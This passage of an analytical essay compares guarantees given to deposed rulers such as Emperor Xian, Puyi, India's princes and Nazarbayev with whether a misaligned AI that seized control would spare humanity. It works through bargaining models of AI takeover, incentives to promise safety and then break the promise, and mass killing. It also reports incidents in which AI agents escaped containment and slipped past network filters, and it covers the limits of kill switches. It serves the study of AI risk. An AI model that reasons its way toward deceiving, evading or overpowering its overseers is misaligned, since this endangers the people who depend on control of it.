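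Keeping the promise carried little risk for Cao Pi. Xian had no army and had been a puppet for more than twenty years before he abdicated, and Cao Pi was his brother-in-law. Cao Pi also benefited from keeping Xian alive, because his own claim to rule rested on the story that Xian had yielded willingly to a worthier man. When a rumour spread that Cao Pi had killed Xian, Liu Bei, a rival who claimed descent from the Han emperors, used it as grounds to take the imperial title in 221. The Jin founders also needed their seizure of the throne to look like a willing abdication, and they let the last Wei emperor live for 36 years as a prince.

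The custom then stopped protecting former emperors. In 403 a general named Huan Xuan made the Jin emperor abdicate and gave him the usual princely title. Another general, Liu Yu, overthrew Huan Xuan the next year in the emperor's name and became the strongest man in the south. In 420 Liu Yu took the throne himself from the last Eastern Jin emperor and made him a prince with the traditional privileges, but in 421 he had soldiers smother him. Liu Yu knew from his own career what an ambitious man could do with a living ex-emperor, and he was in his late fifties with an heir of about fifteen.

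Between 220 and 960, twelve emperors of the major Chinese dynasties formally gave up the throne to the founder of the next one. The first two and the last lived on for more than a decade. Of the other nine, the new rulers killed eight within two years and probably killed the ninth as well. All nine had received titles, and some were children.

The sequence resembles the talion law in Egorov and Sonin's model, since the last emperor of the house that Liu Yu founded was murdered in 479, and so were the last emperors of the southern houses that followed. But victors may instead have copied the most recent precedent, or concluded, as Liu Yu probably did, that an ex-emperor was dangerous. The founder of the Song dynasty broke the pattern in 960 by sparing the boy emperor he displaced. The boy died in 973, and in 1059 the founder's successors gave the boy's family a hereditary dukedom. The Qing,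 the last dynasty, gave a marquisate to a descendant of the Ming emperors in the eighteenth century, but only after hunting down the men who might have claimed the Ming throne.

### China's last emperor

The Qing themselves received terms in 1912. A revolution had broken out at Wuchang in central China the previous October. The historian Edward Rhoads shows in *Manchus and Han* that the dynasty's army fought well and had retaken neighbouring Hankou by 1 November. By then the revolt had spread to several more provinces, and the court had to hand its forces to Yuan Shikai, a general it had earlier dismissed. Yuan negotiated with the republicans, who accepted generous terms to avoid a long war. He and his officers then pushed the court to accept the terms too. On 12 February 1912 the empress dowager announced the abdication of the six-year-old emperor, Puyi.

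Exploring Chinese History's *The Articles of Favorable Treatment* reproduces the eight articles in English. Puyi kept his title, and the Republic was to treat him with the courtesies due to a foreign monarch and pay him 4 million taels of silver a year, later 4 million dollars. He could live in the Forbidden City for the time being and would then move to the Summer Palace. The Republic would protect his private property and would maintain and guard his ancestors' temples and tombs in perpetuity. It would also keep paying the imperial guard, but its War Office took control of the guard, so the court gave up its last soldiers in the same agreement.

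The Republic soon fell behind on its payments to the imperial household. In December 1914 it added seven rules, including requirements that the household use the Republic's calendar and stop granting honours. In July 1917 a monarchist general, Zhang Xun, occupied Beijing and put Puyi back on the throne for twelve days.

Zhang Xun's restoration of Puyi in 1917 was at least as clear a breach as Napoleon's return from Elba, but the Republic left the settlement in place. Puyi was eleven and had not planned the restoration. Duan Qirui, who defeated Zhang, was one of the generals who had pressed the court to abdicate in 1912, so he had some stake in the settlement's reputation.

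Feng Yuxiang, one of the warlords who fought over northern China after Yuan Shikai's death, seized Beijing in October 1924. On 5 November his troops surrounded the Forbidden City and made Puyi accept new terms, which took away his title and his home and cut his subsidy to 500,000 dollars. Puyi left that afternoon. Feng needed public approval because he had just betrayed his own commander, and the subsidy was unpopular. The 1917 restoration had also given the household's enemies an argument against it. Hu Shi, a leading scholar and no monarchist, protested that the Republic had disgraced itself by tearing up an agreement at gunpoint, but Puyi could do nothing except look for a protector.

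Puyi took refuge in the Japanese legation within weeks of his expulsion from the Forbidden City in 1924, and then spent almost seven years in the Japanese quarter of Tianjin. In 1928 soldiers looted the tombs of the Qianlong Emperor and the Empress Dowager Cixi, which the Republic had promised to guard. In November 1931, two months after the Japanese army invaded Manchuria, its officers took him there. They made him head of the puppet state of Manchukuo in 1932 and its emperor two years later.

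Puyi would have been harder for Japan to recruit as emperor in Manchuria if Feng's breach had not ended his comfortable life in Beijing. Japan would have taken Manchuria anyway, though, and could have found another figurehead. Soviet troops captured Puyi in 1945 and returned him to China in 1950. The communist government held him in prison until 1959, then let him live in Beijing as an ordinary citizen until he died in 1967.

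### India's privy purses

When British rule ended in 1947, princes governed more than 500 states within India's new borders. Over the next two years they gave up their territory and powers, mostly by signing agreements with the new government. In return each received a privy purse, a yearly tax-free payment that would pass to his heirs. One such agreement gave the Nawab of Rampur 700,000 rupees a year and let his family keep the titles and dignities it had held before independence (Supreme Court of India, 2019).

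India's 1950 constitution protected these promises. Article 291 made the payments a charge on the national revenues, so parliament did not vote on them each year, and Article 362 told governments to respect the princes' privileges. Vallabhbhai Patel, the minister who had negotiated with the princes, told the assembly drafting the constitution that they had done their part by handing over power, and that failure to pay them would be a breach of faith. Patel died in 1950. The prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, later asked the princes to accept voluntary cuts, but few did.

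In the 1967 election several princes campaigned against the governing Congress party, which then resolved to abolish the princes' purses. These cost roughly 48 million rupees a year, a small part of the national budget. But Prime Minister Indira Gandhi was presenting herself as the champion of the poor, which made maharajas on state pensions an especially useful target.

Abolishing the princes' purses required a constitutional amendment, which needed the support of two-thirds of those voting in each house. The lower house passed one in September 1970. The upper house voted 149 to 75 in favour, a fraction of a vote short of two-thirds. The government then had the president withdraw recognition from all the princes at the same time. The order sent to the ruler of Gwalior on 6 September, reproduced on the Indian case-law site Casemine, ended his recognition in a single sentence, and his purse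 stopped immediately.

The ruler of Gwalior, Madhav Rao Scindia, sued with others, and on 15 December he won. Shah (1970), in *H. H. Maharajadhiraja Madhav Rao Jiwaji ... vs Union Of India*, wrote for the majority of an eleven-judge bench that the president's power to recognise individual rulers did not allow him to abolish the whole class. Members of the lower house shouted "Shame" when the speaker announced the judgment that afternoon (Lok Sabha, *Supreme Court's Judgment on Derecognition of Princes Order*, 1970).

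The victory lasted a year. Gandhi called an early election for March 1971 and won about two-thirds of the seats. Like anyone else, the princes could stand for parliament, and some did. The cricketer Mansoor Ali Khan, whose father had ruled Pataudi, stood to defend the purses and lost. Scindia won a seat. In December parliament passed the Twenty-sixth Amendment, which deleted Articles 291 and 362 and ended the payments. Some princes went back to court, arguing that their agreements were contracts guaranteed by the constitution and that deleting the guarantee damaged the constitution's basic structure. The court rejected the argument (Supreme Court of India, 1993).

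India's princes held the strongest formal guarantee of any sovereigns described here, and it worked for a time. An independent court upheld the constitution when a government tried to bypass it, but the guarantee failed once a government had the votes to change the constitution. Chile's military rulers did better partly because they left the elected governments without such a majority.

The princes lost their pensions but kept palaces, land and public standing, and no government tried to jail them for having ruled. Scindia became a minister in later Congress governments.

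### Nazarbayev's own law

Nursultan Nazarbayev arranged his guarantees while he still ruled Kazakhstan, so he did not need to bargain with an opponent. A 2000 law gave him and his family lifelong immunity, except for high treason. In 2010 parliament gave him the title Leader of the Nation and further privileges. He resigned in March 2019 after almost thirty years in power and nominated a loyal colleague, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, to succeed him. He remained chairman of the Security Council, which oversaw the army and the security services, and Tokayev renamed the capital after him.

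In January 2022 protests over fuel prices turned into riots in which 238 people died. Many protesters blamed Nazarbayev for the country's inequality, and a crowd in the town of Taldykorgan pulled down his statue. Tokayev took over as chairman of the Security Council on 5 January, and the authorities soon arrested Karim Massimov, the head of the security service and a longtime ally of Nazarbayev. Russia and its allies sent troops at Tokayev's request. When Nazarbayev reappeared on video two weeks later, he described himself as a pensioner and said there was no conflict among the country's leaders.

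Nazarbayev lost his legal guarantees after the armed men had gone. In June 2022 a referendum removed his special status from the constitution, with 77 percent in favour, according to Interfax's *Law providing privileges to Kazakh ex-president Nazarbayev, his family to expire* (2022). The following January the Constitutional Court annulled the law on the first president, and parliament repealed it two days later. Tokayev signed the repeal in February, ending the family's immunity and Nazarbayev's lifetime state funding and right to address the nation, as RFE/RL's *Kazakh President Toqaev Signs Law On Stripping Nazarbaev Family Members* reports.

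Nazarbayev kept one protection. The Astana Times' *Kazakh Parliament Repeals Law on First President Status and Immunity* quotes the justice minister as saying that he still had a former president's immunity, though his relatives did not. Some of Nazarbayev's allies lost their posts, and others went to prison or abroad. Tokayev had good reason to leave the immunity in place, since he will need it himself after leaving office. The privileges that belonged to Nazarbayev alone were no use to Tokayev, and removing them was popular.

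### When breaking a promise starts to pay

| Former sovereign | Who owed the promise | How it ended | Lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor Xian and heirs | Wei, then Jin | Invaders killed the last duke | 89 years |
| Napoleon | France, with three guarantors | France did not pay, and he left Elba | 10 months |
| Marie Louise | The allied powers | She died in possession | 33 years |
| Puyi | Republic of China | A warlord rewrote it by force | Almost 13 years |
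| India's princes | Union of India | Constitutional amendment | Almost 22 years |
| Nazarbayev | Kazakhstan | Repeal of his law | Under 4 years after he resigned |

Like the famous exiles, these well-known cases cannot show a typical lifespan, but they help to explain why some promises lasted longer than others.

One danger is that successors who took no part in the bargain will break it. Louis XVIII and Feng Yuxiang broke promises they had not made themselves, and Indira Gandhi broke promises Patel had made. The Jin emperors had signed nothing either, but they kept the Han dukedom going for more than forty years. A personal tie to the bargain does not guarantee much, since Tokayev owed his office to Nazarbayev and still went back on it.

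The commitment problem implies that successors will break a promise to a former sovereign once they gain more than they lose by doing so. His capacity to resist usually shrinks with time. Suppose he could do damage worth 30 if they cheated him immediately, and this falls by a tenth every year. His pension costs them 1 a year. If they value each year at 0.9 of the one before, cancelling a pension that lasts forever saves them 10. They gain by cancelling from year 11, when the damage he could do first falls below 10.

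A pension half as large would last until year 18. If cancelling the full pension would also win the government popularity worth 5, it would last only until year 7. The former sovereign can make the promise last longer by asking for less, and especially by avoiding anything that offends voters. Puyi's lavish court in the Forbidden City did him more harm than good.

A pension is also more likely to last if it ends when the ruler dies, because fewer payments remain each year and cancelling it saves less. With the same numbers, a ruler who expects to live up to 23 more years could keep a pension of 1 a year for life, because the saving from cancelling it never exceeds the damage he could do. A hereditary pension of the same size would be cancelled in year 11. This may partly explain why India's princes lost their payments, which an ageing generation of rulers might have kept if their heirs had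 been promised nothing.

The arithmetic leaves out the chance that an enemy will use the former sovereign. This makes him more dangerous to his successor without making him any safer, because he may not control what others do in his name. Zhang Xun restored the eleven-year-old Puyi to the throne without asking whether he wanted it. A successor who fears this can treat the former sovereign well enough that he has no wish to leave, keep him where nobody can reach him, or kill him. Liu Yu had his predecessor killed, while the allies sent Napoleon to St Helena, in the South Atlantic, after Elba proved too close to France.

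The arithmetic also leaves out successors who gain from keeping the promise. Cao Pi needed a living ex-emperor to show that the man had given up the throne willingly, and Austria wanted Marie Louise in Parma. Neither former sovereign could have forced anyone to keep the promise, but both were safe because they remained useful to their protectors even as they lost power.

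## Would an AI taking control gain by sparing humans?

Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) ask whether humanity could be as safe after losing power to machines as Marie Louise and Emperor Xian were after losing their thrones. They have in mind a misaligned AI, meaning an AI system whose goals differ from those its makers or users intended, that seizes effective control of the world. One argument that it would spare people appeals only to its own interest:

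1. Humans can make a takeover costly. They can switch off computers, cut the power, sabotage factories and fight.
2. People who expect to survive resist less. Those who expect to die whatever they do have nothing to lose, like a ruler gambling for resurrection.
3. An AI that seeks control does better to get it cheaply and with little risk of failure.
4. So it has a reason to offer people safety.

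This argument explains only why an AI would offer to spare people. For people to survive, the AI must also have a reason to keep its word after it has won.

An AI taking control would have reason to offer to spare humans only because they could still resist, by harming it or putting its takeover at risk. If people could do nothing to stop or hurt the AI, their fear or calm would make no difference to its plans.

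### Why the stronger side might settle

Matthew Barnett, who works at Mechanize, a startup that builds training environments for AI, put forward a broader version in April 2024 in a discussion of *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*. Fearon's point is that states usually do better by settling than by fighting, and Barnett extends it to humans and AIs. The parties don't have to like each other. Economists often model strangers as indifferent to one another's welfare, yet their models seldom predict that strangers, firms or countries will fight by default. An AI with goals quite unlike ours might therefore prefer to settle. It might even get rich lawfully, without risking destruction in a failed takeover.

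Suppose an AI and humans are dividing resources worth 100, the AI has an 80 percent chance of winning a war, and the war would destroy 10. The winner gets the remaining 90, so war is worth 0.8 × 90 = 72 to the AI and 0.2 × 90 = 18 to humans. The AI prefers any settlement that leaves it more than 72, and humans prefer any that gives them more than 18. Both sides therefore do better with a settlement that gives humans between 18 and 28 than with war.

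| AI's chance of winning | Destroyed by war | Least that humans would accept | Most that the AI would concede |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10 | 18 | 28 |
| 99.9% | 10 | 0.09 | 10.09 |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The width of the bargaining range always equals the destruction that war would cause. Humans who would almost certainly lose can hope for a decent share if they can destroy a tenth of everything in the process. If they can neither win nor do much damage, every possible settlement gives them almost nothing. Even when the range is wide, a skilful or stubborn AI might concede only the minimum.

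Barnett has suggested that people might live well on a very small share of wealth, which could be true if AI had made the total enormous. He does not treat a settlement as certain, and puts the chance that misaligned AI directly causes human extinction at around 5 percent if AI transforms the economy this century. His critics consider that a large risk.

### Where the settlement could fail

*AGI & War*, a reply to the economist Garett Jones, points out that most of the value of production now goes to human workers, so a conqueror who kills them destroys most of what he could have gained. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be able to do practically any work a person can. Once it existed, an AI taking control would lose much less by killing people, and the bargaining range would shrink towards the last row of the table.

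Settlements also fail when the two sides disagree about who would win. If the AI puts its chance at 99 percent while humans think theirs is 50 percent, and war would still destroy 10 of the 100 units at stake, the AI will concede at most 10.9 and humans will demand at least 45. Barnett accepts that such a mistake could start a war, but argues that people misjudge each other all the time and most of the world is at peace at any given moment.

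That comparison is probably too generous. Countries can judge their chances by thousands of past wars, but nobody has fought a war against an AI. The AI could correct a misjudgment by demonstrating its strength, but a convincing demonstration might do great harm or give away the surprise it needed to win. A settlement accepted today would also have to last while the AI grew stronger, with no obvious way to enforce it. The philosopher Simon Goldstein also applies the bargaining model to AI in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*.

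### What people can still switch off

In 2026 the companies that train AI systems could still stop them, though not always quickly. In July, OpenAI was testing models' cybersecurity skills when the models escaped their isolation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company paused some of its training in August.

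On 20 September another OpenAI agent, which was in training, found a gap in the network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert about 12 minutes after the first question got through, and that an employee confirmed seeing it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically but did not, and staff took about two and a half hours to end it by hand. OpenAI suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) adds that the company abandoned that model and planned a new run.

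The pause lasted until 1 October. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the company's safeguards for each stage from training to public release. Its new system for halting jobs stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also stops it if the system itself goes down, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) reports that the halt acts on the computers that run the models, so it does not depend on researchers building a stop function into their own programs, and that OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without an internet connection.

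These safeguards give people real power over an AI, but the September incident was an easy test of that power, because the agent was looking for answers to a search task and apparently did nothing to prevent its shutdown. A system that halts jobs on OpenAI's research computers also can't stop a copy running elsewhere. Models that staff use in their ordinary work can already reach the internet and the company's internal messages and source code. Stan notes that large models run across data centres around the world, some of which the company may not control.

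Humans may also become less able to resist because AI systems do more than people can watch themselves. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI once used 10,000 agents on a single mathematical problem, and that models in training take large numbers of actions that nobody inspects individually. The company also has its strongest models search for holes in its containment. If people need AI systems to find and stop a misaligned AI, their ability to resist depends on whether those systems remain on their side. Switching AI off will also cost more as more businesses depend on it.

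Some American politicians are trying to preserve the ability to shut down AI systems. A bill introduced in July would let the homeland security secretary order companies to slow or stop a dangerous system, and in September California's governor told state officials to advance a kill switch for the most capable models. Such measures would help only while someone can still find and reach the machines.

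An AI that expected people's power over it to fade would have reason to wait before offering anything. In the table, the least that humans would accept falls from 18 to about 0.1 as the AI's chance of winning rises from 80 to 99.9 percent. But waiting is risky for an AI whose makers may replace it, as OpenAI did with the model it stopped in September. Such an AI has more reason both to make a deal early and to attack early.

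### How resistance can also be a reason to kill

An AI taking control could reduce the threat from people who can resist it by either killing or reassuring them. Ryan Greenblatt makes this point in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He thinks a less powerful AI is more likely to kill large numbers of people because it would find it harder to win or keep power otherwise. He also thinks sparing people could plausibly help the AI keep human allies during a transition.

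Which of these an AI would choose depends on how well each one works. The AI with an 80 percent chance of winning can expect 72 from war against a population that expects to die. Suppose a convincing promise of safety keeps enough people out of the fight to raise that chance to 90 percent and cut the destruction to 5. If the AI spends another 5 on keeping the promise after it wins, it can expect 0.9 × 90 = 81. If a surprise attack that killed most people would instead raise its chance to 95 percent but destroy 15, it could expect 0.95 × 85 = 80.75 from attacking.

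In this invented example, the honest promise beats the massacre by only a quarter of a point. If fewer people believed the promise, so that the AI's chance rose only to 85 percent and the war destroyed 8 points, keeping the promise would be worth about 74, and the massacre would be clearly better for the AI. So people are in the greatest danger when they can do a lot of harm and don't trust the AI's offer, and they probably wouldn't trust an AI that had just attacked them.

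A much stronger AI has little to gain from either killing or sparing humans. An AI with a 99.9 percent chance of winning could improve its odds by at most a tenth of a percentage point by killing people. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano similarly argued, in a comment on Nate Soares's essay *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), that killing people to win is plausible for a weak AI and close to irrelevant for a very powerful one.

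Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, disputes the idea that a powerful AI would leave people alone. He argues that people who have built one superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, could build another, which might threaten the first. He thinks killing everyone would be easier than monitoring billions of clever people who are trying to evade the monitors. Another commenter answered that several superintelligent guards for every human would use few resources compared with the food and energy the human uses. That seems right for an AI with a large industrial base, but an AI that had only just taken over might not have the guards yet.

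Greenblatt thinks an AI might kill billions of people as a by-product of rapid industrial growth while leaving others alive. John Clark Levin, in a 2026 reply, doubts that people would accept this passively. If the oceans were about to boil, he argues, they would fight desperately, and either they would defeat the AI or it would exterminate them to remove the threat. He adds that defences often hold for a while and then collapse, as when an epidemic overwhelms hospitals or an army protecting civilians is beaten.

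Levin's argument assumes that people would understand the danger while they could still act, and that the AI could disarm them only by killing them. An AI that already ran the power stations, factories and armed forces might be able to disarm them without killing them. Survivors could then be numerous and helpless, and their resistance would give the AI little reason either to spare them or to kill them.

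### The difference between promising and sparing

The AI in the example can expect 81 if it keeps its promise of safety. If it breaks the promise after winning, it saves the 5 it would have spent and can expect 0.9 × 95 = 85.5. That is 13.5 more than it could expect from fighting a population that expects to die, and keeping the promise would reduce this gain by 4.5. The AI therefore has an incentive to sound trustworthy until the fighting is over.

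An AI might keep its promise for a time if it still needed people, such as workers to maintain power lines and build robots, or soldiers to fight those who refused the deal. Like the former sovereigns, these people would be safe as long as the AI stood to lose more than it gained by cheating them.

That period might be short. The former sovereign in the earlier example kept his pension until year 11 because the damage he could do fell by only a tenth a year. If that damage had halved every year, his successors would have gained by cancelling the pension in year 2. An AI that can copy itself and build machines may outgrow its need for human helpers at least that fast.

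After that, the argument from resistance gives the AI no reason to protect anyone, and the AI would be like the winner who can never lose in Egorov and Sonin's model. Whether humans survived would then depend on how much the AI would have to give up to keep them alive and whether it cares even slightly about doing so.

### What it costs to keep people alive

Greenblatt thinks an AI would give up very little by sparing humans. Expanding industry as fast as possible would probably make Earth uninhabitable, so keeping people alive would slow the AI down, probably by less than a month and very likely by less than a year. He estimates that this would lose it well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach, since nearly all of them lie beyond Earth. Preserving the planet as well would use more, but probably still less than a billionth. An AI could also spare people without preserving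 their world, for instance by keeping them in a shelter while it destroyed the oceans.

One reply to Barnett, based on present resources, reaches a very different answer. Housing everyone at Bangladesh's density of about 1,300 people per square kilometre would take up around 6 percent of the world's habitable land, but farming now uses 44 percent, and people consume nearly all the raw materials the world produces. An AI in its early stages of growth would want that land and material for power plants and computers, so sparing people would slow it down when growth matters most to it.

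The same reply points out that humans can bargain for no more than the AI would lose by getting rid of them. Spreading disease or destroying food supplies might take far fewer resources than supporting billions of people indefinitely. Suppose today's population needs 20 of the 100 units to go on living as it does. An AI with an 80 percent chance of winning might concede that much, but one with a 99.9 percent chance would concede at most about 10. Some people might survive under such a settlement, but most would be poorer than they are now, and many might starve.

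Both estimates could be correct, since Greenblatt's covers everything the AI will ever have and the one in the reply to Barnett covers what exists now. Greenblatt's figure of one billionth applies to an AI that is willing to wait. If an AI valued each year at 0.9 of the one before, as the successors in the earlier examples did, a month's delay would lose it nearly 1 percent of everything, almost nine million times Greenblatt's figure. Greenblatt allows for such impatience, and notes that an impatient AI would also gain less from a slow takeover and be more willing to make a deal with humans.

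Competition between AIs could have the same effect as impatience. Going a few days faster adds almost nothing to the total that the AIs will eventually share, but it may decide which of them gets most of it. Humans could then die because no AI would risk slowing down first, even though a lone AI would have lost almost nothing by sparing them. In his comment on Soares's essay, Christiano called this the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover.

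### Guesses about how many would die

Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AIs take over, about half of the people then alive will die on average, and that there is about a 25 percent chance that everyone will. He calls his notes low-effort and the subject very speculative. The figures are his judgement and not based on data, but his reasons show what the answer depends on.

Industrial expansion accounts for most of the risk of extinction. He thinks there is an 85 percent chance that an AI would have at least a slight motive to keep humans alive, either because it cared a little itself or because others who cared, such as aliens it might meet, could reward it. He thinks there is a 20 percent chance that such a slight motive would fail, for instance because the AI was impatient or racing against rivals. That gives humans roughly a 70 percent chance of being protected. After some adjustments,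 including one for AIs that care a great deal, he estimates a 15 percent chance that industrial expansion kills everyone.

He adds a 4 percent chance of extinction because an AI actively wants people dead, and 5 percent because killing them helps it win or hold power, bringing the total to about 25 percent. If humanity survives, he guesses that about 35 percent of people die, mostly in the takeover or from the industrial growth that follows.

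Human resistance plays a small part in Greenblatt's estimate, mainly as a reason for the AI to kill people. Only one sentence covers the possibility that sparing people would win the AI allies. Greenblatt hopes people would survive because keeping them alive would take few resources and the AI might care about them slightly. Neither reason depends on what people could do to stop the AI.

The 85 percent estimate is also easy to dispute. A commenter who accepted the structure of Greenblatt's argument put the chance that an AI would care even a little at no more than 10 to 15 percent. At 12 percent, the chance that slight caring protects people falls from roughly 70 percent to 10 percent. Greenblatt has also changed his own estimate of the chance that a takeover would kill more than 99 percent of people, from 50 percent in an earlier comment on Soares's essay to about 20 percent.

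Levin is much gloomier, guessing that about 89 percent of people would die, on average, if an AI took over. He gives a 29 percent chance that AI kills everyone or leaves a tiny remnant in captivity, 8 percent that it kills some intermediate share, and 63 percent that it kills less than 1 percent. The 89 percent seems to be an average over only the first two outcomes, with half of people dying on average in the intermediate cases. If so, he counts every outcome with few deaths as no takeover, and his average leaves out any AI that seizes power and keeps a promise to spare everyone.

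Greenblatt's definition of a takeover excludes cases in which AIs gain power through payment or trade with humans and largely honour the deals. His 50 percent estimate therefore does not cover how people would fare under the kind of settlement Barnett expects.

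## Where does the comparison between a deposed ruler and humanity break down?

Deposed rulers have often survived because another state sheltered them or because their successors expected to need mercy themselves. Humans who lost control to AI systems might have neither protection. But people might be able to check an AI system's promises more thoroughly than a human victor's.

### Nowhere to flee

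Exile protected Mengistu because the people who overthrew him did not also govern Zimbabwe. If AI systems controlled the whole world, people would have no foreign state to flee to, and so would lack what Krcmaric considers a ruler's best guarantee against his enemies.

Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, replies that rival AIs could take the place of sanctuary states. In the model, a superintelligence cares nothing for human welfare and wants zinc, which people own and produce. It is too strong for people to punish, but equally strong AIs control the neighbouring areas, and none can steal from another's area. Each year the local AI can pay for the zinc, steal all of it, or skim part of it. If it steals everything, people permanently move some of their production to the area of a rival that takes less.

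Let S be what the AI gains by stealing everything, T what it gains each year by skimming, and s what it gains each year after people have left. If it values next year at δ times this one, it does better to skim when

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

Suppose an AI can skim 40 every period, or steal 100 once and get 10 in every period after that. It skims as long as its discount factor is at least two-thirds. At a discount factor of 0.9, skimming forever is worth 400 and stealing is worth 190.

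In this model, people work in exchange for refuge. That would make them safer than an exiled ruler, whose host often gains little from him after the first few years. But the model assumes that people can move, that the AIs neither conquer one another nor collude, and that at least one rival takes less. Thompson suggests that a rival might need less zinc or happen to be kinder.

Thompson then considers an AI that rules everyone and has no rivals. Under the same inequality, it still does better to tax people than to plunder them, because people with nothing left to gain stop producing. In the last version, the AI has only one chance to take anything. People can then threaten to produce only what they need to survive, and since the AI cannot take zinc that was never produced, a patient AI pays in advance. Thompson concludes that full plunder requires that people can neither punish the AI nor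 leave, and that the AI is impatient.

This depends on the AI wanting what people produce. Thompson argues that even a far more capable AI might leave simple work to people and use its computing power for harder problems. But people also occupy land and use energy. Suppose the AI could seize resources worth 100 from people, spend 150 on machines to replace them, and gain 60 a year starting next year.

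| Value of next year relative to this one | Plunder | Tax | Replace people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 110 | 80 | 10 |
| 0.7 | 123 | 133 | 90 |
| 0.9 | 190 | 400 | 490 |

In this example, an AI's patience protects people only up to a point. A very patient AI replaces them with machines because it can wait for the benefits. A rival AI would face the same choice, so fleeing to it would not help.

### A winner who never has to step down

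An AI that nobody could ever depose would have no strategic reason for mercy, like a winner in the killing game who can never lose. Whether it spared people would depend on its own preferences and on what it would give up by killing or sparing them.

Promises might last longer under an AI that ruled permanently. Louis XVIII, Feng Yuxiang and Indira Gandhi all broke bargains that other people had made, and an AI that never died or lost an election would have no successor to do the same. But it would probably replace itself with better versions, and any of them might drop the promise. If each replacement had a 1 percent chance of doing so, the promise would have about an even chance of surviving 69 replacements, and an AI might go through that many quickly.

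If several AIs shared control, each might expect to be the weakest one day and so favour a custom of sparing the weak. That custom need not cover humans, just as Venezuela's generals were lenient with one another but not with their followers.

### A gap that keeps widening

Humanity's ability to resist would probably fade much faster than a deposed ruler's, because AI systems would keep improving. This makes it harder to expect a promise to last.

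In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Simon Goldstein expects the balance of power to shift because developers can make AI more capable by adding data and computing power, new abilities sometimes appear suddenly, and AI systems can help to improve AI. Sudden jumps are the most dangerous, because two sides can often adjust a bargain to a gradual change. A fast shift also leaves the declining side less time to find allies or reach an agreement. Humans might therefore attack while they still could, and an AI that foresaw this might attack first.

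Some of the most important concessions would themselves shift power, like the mountain pass in Fearon's model. An AI would become weaker if it let people keep an off switch and stronger if people let it improve itself. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise. He suggests slowing the growth of AI capabilities and ruling out self-improvement, which would have to happen before any AI could refuse.

His argument covers only AI of roughly human power, broadly understood, for which a war would be costly. He thinks bargaining models don't apply to much stronger systems, just as they don't apply to people who step on anthills.

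A settlement can also hold and still leave people worse off than they were before AI. Peaceful bargaining guarantees a party only what it would get if the talks failed, and a strong AI can make that very little. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) calculates what people would need to avoid this outcome. If AI makes resources in human hands s times as productive, people are as well off as before with 1/s of all resources. If the AI neither needs humans nor cares about them, a bargain can leave people better off than before only if they could destroy more than 1/s of what the AI could produce. For example, if s is 10, they would need to be able to destroy more than a tenth.

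Mohseni assumes that the damage people can do shrinks relative to the output of a more capable AI, and concludes that in the end only an AI that cares about people would leave them as well off as before. But the share of resources people need to stay that well off also shrinks as AI makes resources more productive. Mohseni's conclusion holds if the damage people can do, relative to the AI's output, shrinks faster than the share they need. Otherwise a good bargain is possible but not guaranteed, because an AI with more bargaining power might still get people to accept a worse one.

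### Minds that people cannot read

An opposition leader and the ruler he replaces usually know each other's country, army and history. People and AIs would know much less about each other, and Goldstein thinks they would often disagree about who would win a war. Test scores do not translate into chances of victory, and biological weapons might be useless against machines. Developers do not fully understand how the AI systems they train work, and the systems can behave unexpectedly in new situations.

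Many people might also assume that AIs will always be obedient tools, and so see no need to bargain. Both sides would have reason to bluff, and bluffing works better when neither side can measure the other's strength. Goldstein recommends better tests of military abilities, war games, research into how AI systems reach decisions, and AI systems that weigh evidence more like people do.

The ignorance may be mostly on the human side. AI systems learn from an enormous amount of human writing and can study past wars, so an AI might judge its chances fairly well. It would still have to convince people, who would find it hard to tell a sincere promise from a lie. This difference weakens the case for safety most before a takeover, when people must decide whether to believe an offer, because their beliefs matter less afterwards.

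### No shared customs of restraint

Enemies often limit wars by customs that both can recognise, such as sparing prisoners or stopping at a river. Schelling called these focal points. Goldstein explains why they matter with a game in which each side chooses total or limited war. If both choose limited war, each gets 0.4. If both choose total war, each gets 0.1. If only one chooses limited war, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3.

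Limited war is best for both sides, but each should hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to do the same. Custom can give them that confidence, and it works best when the two sides are alike. Armies spare civilians partly to protect their own, but Goldstein notes that AIs may have no civilians, cities or prisoners. Any AI might be able to fight, and the data centres that run AIs may be inside human cities.

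Goldstein proposes creating similarities on purpose. AIs could have their own territory, perhaps in Antarctica, or a clear division between civilian and military systems. He also mentions the physicist Leo Szilard's 1955 suggestion that rivals publish a "price list" of the targets they would destroy in return for each attack. For AIs, the list might match each human city with a group of computers. Goldstein also suggests giving AIs a role in democratic government, since democracies seldom fight one another.

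He may overstate the lack of symmetry. Chip factories, power stations and data centres are physical things that an AI would want to keep, and "we spare yours if you spare ours" is an easy rule to understand. But the rule protects people only while they can still damage the AI's machines. A deposed ruler also has the advantage that his successors already know what retirement and exile look like, whereas there is no established idea of what a retired humanity would be entitled to.

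### Nobody can surrender for humanity

A ruler can resign and tell his soldiers to stop fighting, but no person or government could do this for all humans. *Agenda* (2026), which proposes ways to trade with partly misaligned AIs, notes that no single company can credibly commit the resources of civilisation.

Suppose an AI needed promises from 100 separate groups, and there was a 99 percent chance for each group that its members would keep the promise. The chance that all 100 groups would keep their promises is about 37 percent. If the AI feared that one group might build a rival, the promises would be worth much less to it than a ruler's resignation is to his successors. It might offer less in return, or insist on disarming everyone before it promised anything.

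Because humanity is divided, an AI could also bargain with one country or company at a time, as governments do when they offer amnesty to rebels who surrender. Those that settled early might get good terms because the AI would still need them. Each settlement would weaken those that hadn't settled, making a guarantee that covers everyone less likely.

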